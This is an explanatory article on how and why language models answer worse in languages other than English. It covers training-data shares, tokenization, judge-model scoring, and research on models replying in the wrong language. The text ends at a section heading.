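# Why language models answer better in English: measuring response quality across languages

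## What it means for a model to answer better in English

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accept requests in dozens of languages, and most of them answer best in English. Suppose a user asks such a model, in English, how to keep a sourdough starter alive during a two-week trip. The model recommends feeding the starter, putting it in the refrigerator, and feeding it again after the trip before baking. Another user asks the same thing in Russian: «Как сохранить закваску, если я уезжаю на две недели?»

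The Russian user can get a worse answer in three ways. The model may give worse advice, such as recommending a warm shelf without mentioning the refrigerator, so that the starter spoils. It may give sound advice in poor Russian, with some wrong case endings and «стартер», which most Russian readers know as a car part, used for "starter". Or it may give the same good advice the first user got, but in English, which doesn't help someone who reads only Russian.

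*Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls the language a model handles best its dominant language. The quality gap is the difference in answer quality between the dominant language and another on the same requests. Yang and colleagues name English and Chinese as the "first-class" languages of current models, and which of them dominates depends on the model. English is clearly dominant for Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Qwen2 7B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, handles Chinese about as well as English.

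### How a dominant language arises

Pre-training is the first stage of building a chat model and uses by far the most text. The model processes a huge collection of documents and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. Most of what a model can do with Russian grammar or bread-making comes from this stage. Some of what it learns from English text carries over to other languages, so it can often answer in Russian about subjects covered mainly in its English training text. But the carry-over is incomplete, and when a language has little training text, the model has few examples of how people write about a subject in that language.

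Much of the text that language models train on comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes an archive of the web about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. According to a Mozilla Foundation study, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 trained on filtered versions of this archive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that, among pages with a usable amount of text in the August 2026 crawl, 35.9% were in English only, 25.0% combined English with another language, and 37.3% had no English. Counts that assign each page to its main language, as Common Crawl's own statistics do, put English at roughly 40%. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair et al., 2026) puts the figure at 42%, compared with English's 18% share of the world's speakers.

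Other published figures differ a good deal, partly because they count different things. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites regardless of size and puts English at 49.5% in mid-August 2026, Russian at 3.4% and Chinese at 1.3%. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, from an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts English at about 20% of webpages and Chinese at 19%. The Common Crawl figure is the most useful of these for explaining how models behave, since developers draw on that archive rather than the web as a whole.

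English makes up two-fifths of the web, and developers have often given it a larger share of their training text. Takase and Honda (2026) note in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* that about 90% of the documents in the pre-training text of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, were English. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda estimated them for other open models. They had each model generate 100,000 passages from only the marker that opens a text, then ran language-identification software on the output. The English share was far higher than in Common Crawl, even for models designed to be multilingual. The method assumes that a model's unprompted output contains languages in similar proportions to its training text. Takase and Honda checked this against Llama 2, where the order of languages matched the published one fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80),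 though a match in order is weak evidence that the exact percentages are right.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not yet reliably answer requests. Given the sourdough question, it might well produce four more questions, as if continuing a forum page. To teach it to answer requests, developers use instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers. Many then collect preference data, which records the answer a person or another model chose from each pair, and train the model to produce answers like the chosen ones.

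English dominates instruction data too. *Multi-SFT* (2026), which presents about 503,000 request-and-answer pairs in five European languages, calls the focus on English a pervasive limitation of existing instruction data. Yang and colleagues describe good multilingual instruction and preference data as scarce and expensive, especially for languages with little text. It is expensive because somebody has to write, translate or at least check each good Russian answer, for example, whereas a crawler can cheaply collect existing Russian web pages. Wilson and colleagues give a rough indication of the imbalance. They found that on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share datasets of all kinds, English alone accounts for 57% of dataset volume, and multilingual datasets that include English account for another 30%.

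The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, adds a further handicap. Its vocabulary is fixed, with roughly 100,000 to 260,000 entries in recent models. *The African Language Tax* (2026) explains that character sequences that are frequent in the tokenizer's training text become single tokens, while rare ones stay in short pieces, down to individual bytes for scripts that the vocabulary barely covers. Developers train tokenizers on the same text as the models, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) notes, so a language that is rare in pre-training is also split into more tokens.

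In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) reports that gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, uses on average 1.3 tokens for an English word, 1.5 for a French one and 1.7 for a German one. Czech and Polish words take between 2.2 and 3.7. Gubler warns that such numbers do not compare cleanly across languages. A Polish word, for instance, often carries in its ending what English puts into a separate word, so it would probably need more tokens even with an ideal tokenizer. For a fairer comparison, *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) uses texts with the same meaning in every language. *The African Language Tax* cites a 2023 finding by Petrov and colleagues that one language needed up to about fifteen times as many tokens as another for the same meaning.

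More pieces make replies slower and more expensive, and a long conversation sooner exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once. Each training step also covers less content, so the model learns less from the text of a language that already has little. It is hard to isolate how much this affects the quality of answers, because the languages that tokenizers split into the most pieces are mostly the ones with the least training text. For Russian, the disadvantage has shrunk considerably. The recent tokenizers in Gubler's comparison fit 2.6 to 3.8 times as much Russian into each token as the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

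Researchers classify languages by resource level, the amount of text available for training. English is a high-resource language and Swahili a low-resource one. The number of speakers is a poor predictor of resource level. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers, yet W3Techs finds it on about 0.1% of websites, and the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* describes the same mismatch for languages of low- and middle-income countries generally. Resource level can also differ between stages of training. Russian is the second most frequent language in Common Crawl, according to Takase and Honda, but having many web pages doesn't guarantee that a language has good instruction data.

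### How researchers compare answers across languages

To measure a quality gap, researchers give a model the same requests in several languages. These are called parallel prompts, and the English and Russian sourdough questions are one pair. Without them, Russian answers might get lower marks only because Russian speakers had asked harder questions. Translating by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues translated 1,000 English requests with Google Translate. The risk is that a mistranslation changes the request. If the software had translated the sourdough "starter" as «стартер», which means a car's starter motor, the model might reasonably have answered with advice about a car.

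People who can grade answers well in seven or ten languages are hard to find and expensive, so many studies use a judge model, a language model prompted to grade or compare the answers of other models. In the simplest setup, the judge is given one request and one answer and returns a pointwise score, perhaps 9 out of 10 for the English sourdough answer and 6 for the Russian one. Yang and colleagues' prompt for the judge lists five criteria. The answer should be in the language of the instruction (unless the instruction asks for another), address the request, be coherent, be grammatical and fluent, and be helpful, relevant, detailed and accurate. The judge writes a one-sentence explanation and then a single score from 0 to 10, so factual errors, grammatical errors and answering in the wrong language all lower the same score.

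In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. Of two Russian answers about the starter, it should choose the one that mentions the refrigerator. Judge models tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so Yang and colleagues ran each pairwise comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. To count as better, an answer had to win both rounds, or win one and draw the other.

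A model's win rate is the share of such comparisons it wins against one fixed opponent, so a model that wins 30 out of 100 has a win rate of 30%. A higher win rate in one language doesn't necessarily mean better answers, because the opponent has to answer in that language too. If the opponent's answers are worse in Russian than in English, a model can have a higher win rate in Russian without answering any better there.

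A reward model also grades answers, but developers train it to do this, usually on preference data, instead of prompting a general model. It outputs only a number, say 2.3 for the answer with the refrigerator and −0.7 for the one without. The numbers have no natural unit and serve mainly to rank answers. Developers usually use reward models to train chat models, but researchers can use them as graders too.

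A reply is off-target if it is not in the language the user requested or, if they didn't request one, the language they wrote in. English advice in response to the Russian sourdough question is off-target, but a user can ask in Russian for an English cover letter and get an on-target reply in English. Language identification software detects most off-target replies without anyone having to judge their quality.

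### Three quantities in one gap

A difference between English and Russian scores can therefore combine three quantities. The first is content quality, meaning whether the advice about the starter is right and complete. For most purposes, clumsy Russian counts here too, because a judge prompt like that of Yang and colleagues includes fluency in the same grade. The second is reply language, or how often the model fails to answer in Russian. The third is judge error, since a judge model may grade equally good answers more harshly or more leniently in one language than in another.

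A little arithmetic shows how they combine. Let E be the quality that the English answers deserve on average, and R the quality that the model's answers deserve when they are in Russian. Let b be the number of points that the judge wrongly takes off a Russian text compared with an English one, p the share of replies to Russian requests that come back in English, and s the score that the judge gives to those. If the off-target replies would have been of ordinary quality in Russian, then:

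measured gap = (E − R) + b + p × (R − b − s)

The first term is the difference in content, the second is judge error, and the third is the effect of off-target replies. In an invented example, the English answers deserve 9 and the Russian ones 8, the judge scores Russian half a point too low, and two in ten replies to Russian prompts are in English and score 0. The Russian average is then 6.0, and the measured gap is 3.0 points. Of that gap, 1 point comes from worse content, 0.5 from judge error, and 1.5 from the replies in the wrong language.

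The third term depends on the judge's instructions as much as on the model. If those instructions did not mention the language of the reply, the judge might give those two English replies the full 9, as it would for an English request. The Russian average would rise to 7.8 and the gap would fall to 1.2, even though the model's answers were the same. Judge error can also hide part of a real difference in quality. For example, a judge that overlooks wrong case endings scores Russian answers too high, which makes b negative.

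## Judge scores for the same questions in several languages

The most common way to measure a quality gap combines parallel prompts with pointwise scores. Researchers translate a set of requests, usually from English, collect the model's answers in every language, have a judge model grade each one, and compare the average grades. Researchers need many requests because the grades for a single request can easily differ by chance.

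The details of the test setup can change the result a good deal. A model's answers vary between attempts, so it matters whether researchers collect one answer per request or ten. Some judges see only the request and the answer, while others also get a correct answer for comparison.

### Llama 3 in seven languages

Yang and colleagues used this design in October 2024 on Llama 3 8B, now an old model. They drew 100 requests at random from a translated version of Alpagasus, a collection of 9,000 request-and-answer pairs filtered for quality from a larger set. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 10.

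| Language | Mean score | Points below English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.60 | – |
| Spanish | 8.34 | 1.26 |
| Italian | 6.66 | 2.94 |
| French | 6.43 | 3.17 |
| German | 4.69 | 4.91 |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.39 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 8.84 |

The amount of web text in each language doesn't explain this order. Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl but ranks second to last here, and German scores well below Italian. The Japanese score is low enough to need a separate explanation. If the 100 Japanese answers averaged 0.76, their scores total 76, so at most 15 of them can have scored 5 or more.

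Yang and colleagues give a likely reason in a note to their table, where they warn that Llama 3 8B tends to reply off-target in some languages and name Japanese and Russian as examples. Under their judge prompt, a sound answer in English could then get a very low grade. (GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, put the seven languages in the same order when it graded the same answers, but with smaller gaps.)

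### Two models with the same judge

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. They used other developers' published translations for German, French, Russian and Chinese, and translated the questions into Spanish with Google Translate. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers on a ten-point scale.

| Language | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
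|---|---|---|
| English | 8.20 | 8.35 |
| Spanish | 7.51 | 7.87 |
| French | 7.21 | 7.92 |
| German | 6.36 | 7.99 |
| Russian | 5.86 | 7.81 |
| Chinese | 5.64 | 8.39 |

The two models score almost the same in English, but Llama 3 scores more than two points lower in Russian and Chinese than in English, while Qwen2's scores all lie within 0.6 points of each other. Qwen2 scores highest in Chinese, but its 0.04-point lead over English is far too small to be meaningful with 80 questions.

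Comparing two models helps show how much of a score gap could come from the judge marking down all Russian text by the same amount. Between English and Russian, Qwen2 lost 0.54 points and Llama 3 lost 2.34. Unless Qwen2 actually answers better in Russian than in English, such a penalty could explain at most 0.54 points of either gap, so at least 1.8 points of Llama 3's gap must have another cause.

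That cause could be worse content or replies in the wrong language. Yang and colleagues say that Qwen2 seldom replies in the wrong language and that Llama 3 often does, so these replies probably account for some of the 1.8 points. The argument also depends on the judge scoring both models' Russian by the same standard, which it may not do if, for example, it penalizes clumsy Russian more than clumsy English.

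Llama 3's gap between English and Russian was 7.4 points on the Alpagasus requests but only 2.3 points here. The same model was tested both times, with different questions and a different grading procedure. The size of a gap on a ten-point scale therefore depends on the test, and comparing gaps from different tests makes little sense.

### Win rates against a fixed opponent

Yang and colleagues' third test, X-AlpacaEval, uses pairwise comparisons on 805 requests in each language. GPT-4 sees a model's answer next to GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same request and writes a single letter to name the better one. The scoring software takes into account how probable each letter was, so a very close decision counts as roughly half a win. These are some of the win rates, in percent:

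| Model | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.9 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.7 | 32.6 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 37.7 | 24.7 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 44.2 | 47.0 |
| Aya 23 8B | 15.3 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 18.5 | 18.0 |

The win rate of a Llama 3 model almost nine times larger was 15 points higher in English but only about one point higher in German and Russian. If the smaller model's only problem had been a lack of knowledge, the larger one should have done much better in those languages too. The judge prompt for this test also asks for answers in the language of the instruction, so replies in the wrong language are again a plausible explanation.

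The last two rows show no English advantage. Aya 23, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, beat GPT-4 Turbo more often in German and Russian than in English. Its German isn't necessarily better than its English, though, since GPT-4 Turbo's answers may be worse in German.

A small calculation shows how much this can hide. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, a software package for tests of this kind, have the judge score both answers from 0 to 10. They then convert the two scores into the probability that the model beats its opponent:

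probability of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (model's score − opponent's score)))

A model's probability of winning depends only on the difference between its score and its opponent's. If the model scores 8 in English and the opponent scores 9, the probability is 43%. If they score 6 and 7 in Russian, it is still 43%, although the Russian user gets an answer that is two points worse. If the opponent scored only 5 in Russian, the probability would rise to 57%. GPT-4o mini's similar win rates across the five languages could therefore mean that it answers equally well in all of them, or that it gets worse in the same languages as GPT-4 Turbo. Since OpenAI made both models, shared weaknesses would not be surprising.

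More recent win rates show the same difficulty. Lushtaku and colleagues tested eight small open models in Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese on m-Arena-Hard, a set of 498 difficult requests machine-translated from English. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, judged their answers against those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All eight models had their highest win rate in Chinese.

Qwen3.5 9B, a Chinese model, predictably did best in Chinese, winning 57% of comparisons there and 41% to 42% in the other languages. But Olmo 3 7B, an American model, also won more often in Chinese (20%) than in Polish and Ukrainian (3%). Even EuroLLM 9B, whose developers built it mainly for European languages, won 10% in Chinese and 2% in Polish and Ukrainian, although some of its inputs were cut to fit its length limit.

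Some of this may reflect real differences in quality, since there is far more Chinese training text than Polish or Ukrainian. But such different models all do best in Chinese, so Gemini's Chinese answers or the judge's treatment of Chinese may well be part of the reason. The results also can't be used to measure the gap with English, because the English version of the test uses different opponents.

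### Advice questions in six languages

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, returned to pointwise scores and used questions closer to what people ask chatbots. They took the English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and removed those about programming errors, which would have dominated the sample. They then used software to group the remaining requests by meaning and wrote 20 questions based on the groups.

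The questions ask, for example, how to sleep better, how to prepare for a job interview, and how to plan a week of meatless meals with 120 grams of protein a day. Jain and Chopra tried to keep cultural cues out, though one question gives the price of a house in lakhs, an Indian unit of 100,000.

Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the questions into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Five open models answered each question ten times in each language: Qwen3 14B, two sizes of Cohere's Aya, Magistral from the French company Mistral, and Sarvam-M, built by an Indian company on a Mistral model. Each model produced 200 answers per language, for a total of 6,000. A standing instruction told the models which language to answer in, which should have reduced replies in the wrong language, although Jain and Chopra did not count them.

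The judge was Command A, another Cohere model. It graded completeness, linguistic quality, factual correctness, practical usefulness and risk, and gave an overall score from 1 to 5. It also received eight other answers to the question, chosen at random and ungraded, as examples of what to expect.

All five models scored highest in English, and they scored consistently lower in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in Chinese and Portuguese. The larger Aya model's scores varied less across languages than the smaller one's. Training after the first stage also seems to matter. Magistral and Sarvam-M started from the same Mistral model, but Sarvam-M did relatively well in Hindi and Magistral in Chinese and Portuguese.

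Jain and Chopra used the Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. For each model, the test ranks all the grades from lowest to highest, ignoring language, and then calculates a number, H, that measures how much the average rank differs between languages. With six languages, H would average about 5 if language made no difference, and would exceed 11 only one time in twenty. Jain and Chopra got values from 611 for Magistral to 929 for Qwen3 14B, which are far too high to be due to chance.

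H also indicates the size of the effect, because dividing it by the number of grades minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks associated with language. If the test used all 1,200 grades for each model, that share ranges from 51% for Magistral to 77% for Qwen3 14B. For these questions and this judge, then, the language of the request mattered more than the question itself or differences between attempts.

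The extremely small p-values are weaker evidence about other questions. The test treats the 1,200 grades as independent, but ten answers by one model to the same question are very similar. Repeating the questions shows quite precisely how the models handle these 20, but 20 questions are a small sample of what people ask. Eleven of them concern business or health, and some, such as the one about marketing on Instagram, cover subjects on which English training text may be especially plentiful.

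The choice of judge is also a weakness. Jain and Chopra chose the judge's set-up by having the larger Aya model write answers at five intended levels of quality and checking which set-up recovered those levels most reliably. This test shows that the judge can distinguish good Hebrew answers from bad ones, but not that it grades Hebrew as generously as English, because an answer Aya intended as "level 4" may be worse in Hebrew than in English. They also tried to rule out such a bias by translating some answers between English and Hindi.

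### Larger and newer models

The models in these tests were mostly small, but *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) included some much stronger ones. It tested ten models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. Two medical experts fluent in English and the target language checked every translation, and the judge received a checked reference answer along with each reply.

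The judge gave five grades from 1 to 5, for completeness, agreement with the reference answer, agreement with medical consensus, clinical appropriateness and safety, and the overall score is their average. Wrong language, bad terminology and poor fluency did not count directly. The judge only flagged them separately, so the overall score is closer to a measure of content than the one Yang and colleagues used. The table gives the averages over the three sources of questions for five of the models:

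| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.10 | 4.13 | 4.57 | 4.51 | 4.30 | 4.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.74 | 3.86 | 4.09 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.31 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 3.52 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.14 | 3.74 | 4.14 | 3.74 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.04 | 3.59 | 3.71 | 3.32 | 3.19 | 2.11 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the only two proprietary models in this part of the study, scored lowest in English. The other eight models all scored lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, taken together, than in the six languages with more resources, by up to 1.38 points. Qwen2.5 again scored as well in Chinese as in English, but it scored more than two points lower in Swahili and Zulu. Size alone does not prevent this gap, since Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 each have at least 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that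 training adjusts).

Language problems were common in the languages with low scores. Across all ten models, the judge flagged wrong or mixed languages in 17.0% of Swahili answers and 30.9% of Zulu answers. It flagged major fluency problems in 39.6% of Swahili answers and 52.7% of Zulu answers. Language did not count directly toward the score, but some answers may have lost points because the judge, or a patient, could hardly understand the advice.

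DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores higher than GPT-5.4, from March 2026, in English but lower in every other language. It seems unlikely that the older model knows more medicine only in English. The difference may come from the prompt's instruction to give the answer without explanations. A model that follows this strictly gives shorter answers and may lose points for completeness. Whatever the reason, small differences near the top of the scale are weak evidence about medical quality.

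*HealMed* also addresses an old concern about this design, that bad translations of the questions might cause the gap. For five of the open models, Chen and colleagues compared scores on the expert-checked questions and reference answers with scores on the original machine translations. The scores changed by an average of 0.06 to 0.12 points, depending on the language, and fell more often than they rose after the experts' corrections. The same five models scored between 0.8 and 2.2 points lower in Zulu than in English. Mistranslation can explain only a small part of such gaps, at least when the machine translations are as good as these, which the experts rated above 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy on average.

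Small open models don't always score highest in English either. *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (2025) compared short texts that models wrote as a test of their everyday knowledge. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models scored higher in English, but the advantage for English was much smaller for EuroLLM and Salamandra, two European model families. The two judges sometimes disagreed about the same model in the same language. In one condition, one of the judges, JudgeLM, rated texts in Valencian, a variety of Catalan, about as highly as English ones.

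### What a difference in averages cannot separate

Different combinations of content quality, reply language and judge error can produce the same average. For example, Llama 3 could have scored 2.21 in Russian by always replying in Russian with very poor answers. It could also have done so if about 26 replies in 100 were in Russian and as good as its Spanish ones, which averaged 8.34, while the rest were in English and scored zero. In the first case the model would need to learn much more about Russian or the subjects of the questions, whereas in the second it would mostly need to stop replying in English.

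The absence of a gap is just as ambiguous. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores for the same content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a scale from 1 to 5, with Hindi and Hebrew scoring highest. GPT-5.4's averages across all nine languages in *HealMed* span just under 0.5 points, so a judge error of that size could produce the whole pattern or hide a real English advantage. If Command A also scored Hindi and Hebrew too high in Jain and Chopra's results, the answers in those languages were even worse than their scores suggest.

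More questions would make each average more precise, but each would still combine the three quantities. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their first table may contain this kind of judge error, so they also compared answers within one language. Reply language is the easiest of the three to measure separately, using language identification software.

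## How often models reply in the wrong language, and why

Translation software sometimes produced text in the wrong language before chatbots were common. Many translation models had learned mostly from pairs of texts in which one side was English. When such a model had to translate between two other languages, such as German and Korean, it sometimes produced English. Researchers called this "off-target translation". *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists related terms such as "accidental translation" and "source language hallucination". In June 2024, *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues) introduced the term "language confusion" for the same failure in chat models, along with a test for it, the Language Confusion Benchmark.

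### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The benchmark covers Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. In its monolingual setting, a model should answer each of 2,600 requests in the language of the request, such as a question in Spanish about how to escape from a helicopter trapped in water. In the cross-lingual setting, 4,500 English requests include an instruction to reply in one of the other 14 languages, such as "Reply in Turkish" at the end. Marchisio and colleagues left out requests for code, lists or one-word answers, because language identification works badly on short or unusual text.

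The scoring software splits each reply into lines and runs fastText, a language identification program, on every line of more than four words. One line in the wrong language makes the whole reply fail:

line-level pass rate = replies with no wrong-language line / all replies

A second check looks for words from other languages in the replies that passed the first. Software can't reliably identify the language of a single word, so this check uses simpler rules. In Russian, Chinese and other languages with non-Latin scripts, it searches for common English words. In languages that use Latin letters, it searches for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a German reply.

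word-level pass rate = replies with no wrong-language line and no stray word / replies with no wrong-language line

Suppose a model answers 100 Russian requests. Twenty replies contain at least one English line, so the line-level pass rate is 80%. Of the other 80, 4 contain a stray English word, so the word-level pass rate is 76/80, or 95%. The word-level rate means little without the line-level rate because it leaves out replies that failed the line-level check. A model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic requests in English and one entirely in Arabic has a word-level pass rate of 100%.

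Neither rate distinguishes a reply with one English line from a reply entirely in English. Chen and colleagues proposed a graded measure based on the share of text in each language. If a model should write only Russian, and a share p of its text is Russian and the rest English, the measure is:

confusion = −(1 − p) × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

The measure is 0.24 with 10% English and 2.17 with 90% English. It ranks models and languages much as the line-level pass rate does (the rank correlations are −0.72 in the monolingual setting and −0.87 in the cross-lingual one), so the simpler pass rate seems good enough for most comparisons.

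### Results for the models of 2023 and 2024

These are some of the line-level pass rates, in percent, that Marchisio and colleagues measured. Every column except the last is from the monolingual setting.

| Model | All 15 languages | German | Russian | Japanese | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 59.0 | 88.9 | 7.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 31.0 | 77.0 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
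| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 81.4 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.1 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 92.4 |

Llama 3 70B failed on most German requests and on every Korean one, mostly by replying in English. Its pass rate in Spanish was 98.3%, which helps explain why it did so much better in Spanish than in German on X-AlpacaEval. This explanation fits Russian less well, because the model did as badly in Russian as in German on X-AlpacaEval but replied in Russian to about three quarters of the requests in this benchmark. Either it behaves differently on the two sets of requests, or its Russian answers were also worse.

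OpenAI's models and Cohere's Command R models almost always replied in the language of the request. Some of their few failures are probably errors by the language identification software. All of these models did worst or nearly worst in Indonesian, with pass rates of 92% to 97%, and the software can easily mistake Indonesian for Malay. Small differences between pass rates near 99% therefore mean little.

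The cross-lingual setting was harder for every model. GPT-4o passed about 97% of the simpler requests but only 82% of a set of complex ones. Length by itself made no clear difference. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the language instruction was a separate sentence, but 69% when it was part of a longer one, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

The benchmark cuts replies off after 100 tokens. A model whose tokenizer splits Hindi into many pieces therefore writes less Hindi before the cut and has fewer chances to make a mistake.

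### When the prompt names the reply language

Yang and colleagues measured how often Llama 3 8B replied in the wrong language on MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems that people translated into ten languages. Their prompt named the reply language twice, the second time in a plain request to answer in it, but the model still answered 84 of the 250 Chinese problems and 70 of the Japanese ones in the wrong language.

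Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, ran the same model on the monolingual half of the Language Confusion Benchmark, where nothing but the request itself indicates the language. The table shows the percentage of replies that failed in each test:

| Language | Language not named (Nie and colleagues) | Language named (Yang and colleagues) |
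|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 27.0 | 1.2 |
| French | 40.7 | 1.6 |
| German | 81.0 | 1.6 |
| Russian | 72.0 | 7.6 |
| Japanese | 86.0 | 28.0 |
| Chinese | 80.7 | 33.6 |

The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the two teams used different language identification software. But the drop from 81% to 1.6% in German is too large for those differences to explain all of it. Llama 3 could write German well enough to solve arithmetic problems in it, but usually replied in English unless the prompt asked for German. Asking for Japanese or Chinese often didn't work. A language's resource level doesn't predict how often the problem occurs. The rate of wrong-language replies was 20.4% in Swahili and 12.4% in Thai, but only 2.4% in Bengali.

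Most of the failed replies in Nie and colleagues' test were probably in the wrong language from start to finish. Across all languages, 36.5% of replies passed and 39.9% of lines were in the right language. If the failed replies had contained only an occasional English line, the share of lines in the right language would be much higher.

### The point where a reply switches language

A model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software usually draws the next token at random from the more probable ones. Suppose a Russian reply about sourdough has reached «Поставьте закваску в» ("put the starter in the"). The word «холодильник» might have a probability of 70% and the English "fridge" 5%, so about one reply in twenty would use the English word here. Because the model predicts each token from the text so far, further English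 words become more probable after "fridge".

Marchisio and colleagues use the term "confusion point" for the place where the first wrong-language token appears. They found nine such points in 15 Chinese replies by Command R, which totaled 1,500 tokens. The model was sampling from an average of 3.6 candidate tokens at these points and 1.6 elsewhere. Nine cases are few, but they suggest that a switch is most likely where several continuations are plausible. Stray words also become more common at higher temperatures, which make the model pick less probable tokens more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Command R's average word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5% across six languages with non-Latin scripts.

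Random sampling explains only some of these errors. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the points where Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, slipped into the wrong language while translating English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. The wrong-language token was the most probable one in 56.74% of cases, so always choosing the most probable token would not have prevented those errors. But in 99.29% of cases, at least one of the three most probable tokens was in the right language.

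Part of the reason lies in how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and stores another list, e, for every token. The score that determines a token's probability is:

score = length of h × length of e × cosine of the angle between h and e

The cosine measures how well the token fits the context. The length of e doesn't depend on the context, so a token with a long e always has an advantage. If "fridge" has a length of 1.2 and a cosine of 0.50, it scores higher than «холодильник» with a length of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.55, because the products are 0.60 and 0.55. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens and 4.6% of Latin-script tokens are among the 5% with the longest e, compared with 0.14% of tokens from the remaining scripts. Zhang and colleagues note that this can't explain switches between English and Chinese, because tokens in both languages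 tend to have a long e.

Nie and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and a technique called TunedLens estimates which token the model would produce if it stopped after a given layer. In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated the top ten candidates whatever the language of the request. Tokens of the right language overtook English in the last few layers when the reply stayed in that language, but not when it was about to switch. This suggests that the model does much of its processing in a form close to English and sometimes fails to convert the result into the right language.

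A single token can decide the language of much of what follows. At each confusion point, Nie and colleagues replaced Llama 3's token with the one a multilingually tuned version would have produced, then let Llama 3 continue. The average line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, and the Russian rate from 28.0% to 78.6%. Llama 3 could evidently continue in Russian once it had been started off, but the experiment didn't measure the quality of its Russian answers.

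### What multilingual tuning changes

English-heavy instruction tuning seems to have caused much of Llama 3's problem. Marchisio and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B stayed in the right language 94.7% of the time before instruction tuning and 12.1% of the time afterwards, averaged across Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese. The untuned model's replies weren't necessarily useful, since these figures measure only whether the model stayed in the language.

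Llama 3.1, which Meta optimized for conversations in several languages, passed almost every time. Marchisio and colleagues found this for the 70B version, and Nie and colleagues found it for the 8B version in 2025. But Meta changed more than one thing between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so a better comparison is with the Llama 3 8B from the replacement experiment that another developer had trained further on chats in many languages. It passed 96.8% of the time, against 36.5% for the original Llama 3 8B.

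Marchisio and colleagues also tested the effect directly by tuning an untuned Command R model on different data. Before tuning, its pass rate was 86.2%. Tuning on English examples alone lowered the rate to 77.8%, while tuning on a mixture with only 10% non-English examples raised it to 98.3%. In the cross-lingual setting, both tuned versions scored about 78%, perhaps because that setting mainly requires following an English instruction.

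So a small amount of multilingual data can nearly eliminate replies in the wrong language, though a large gap in content could remain.

### Remedies during generation

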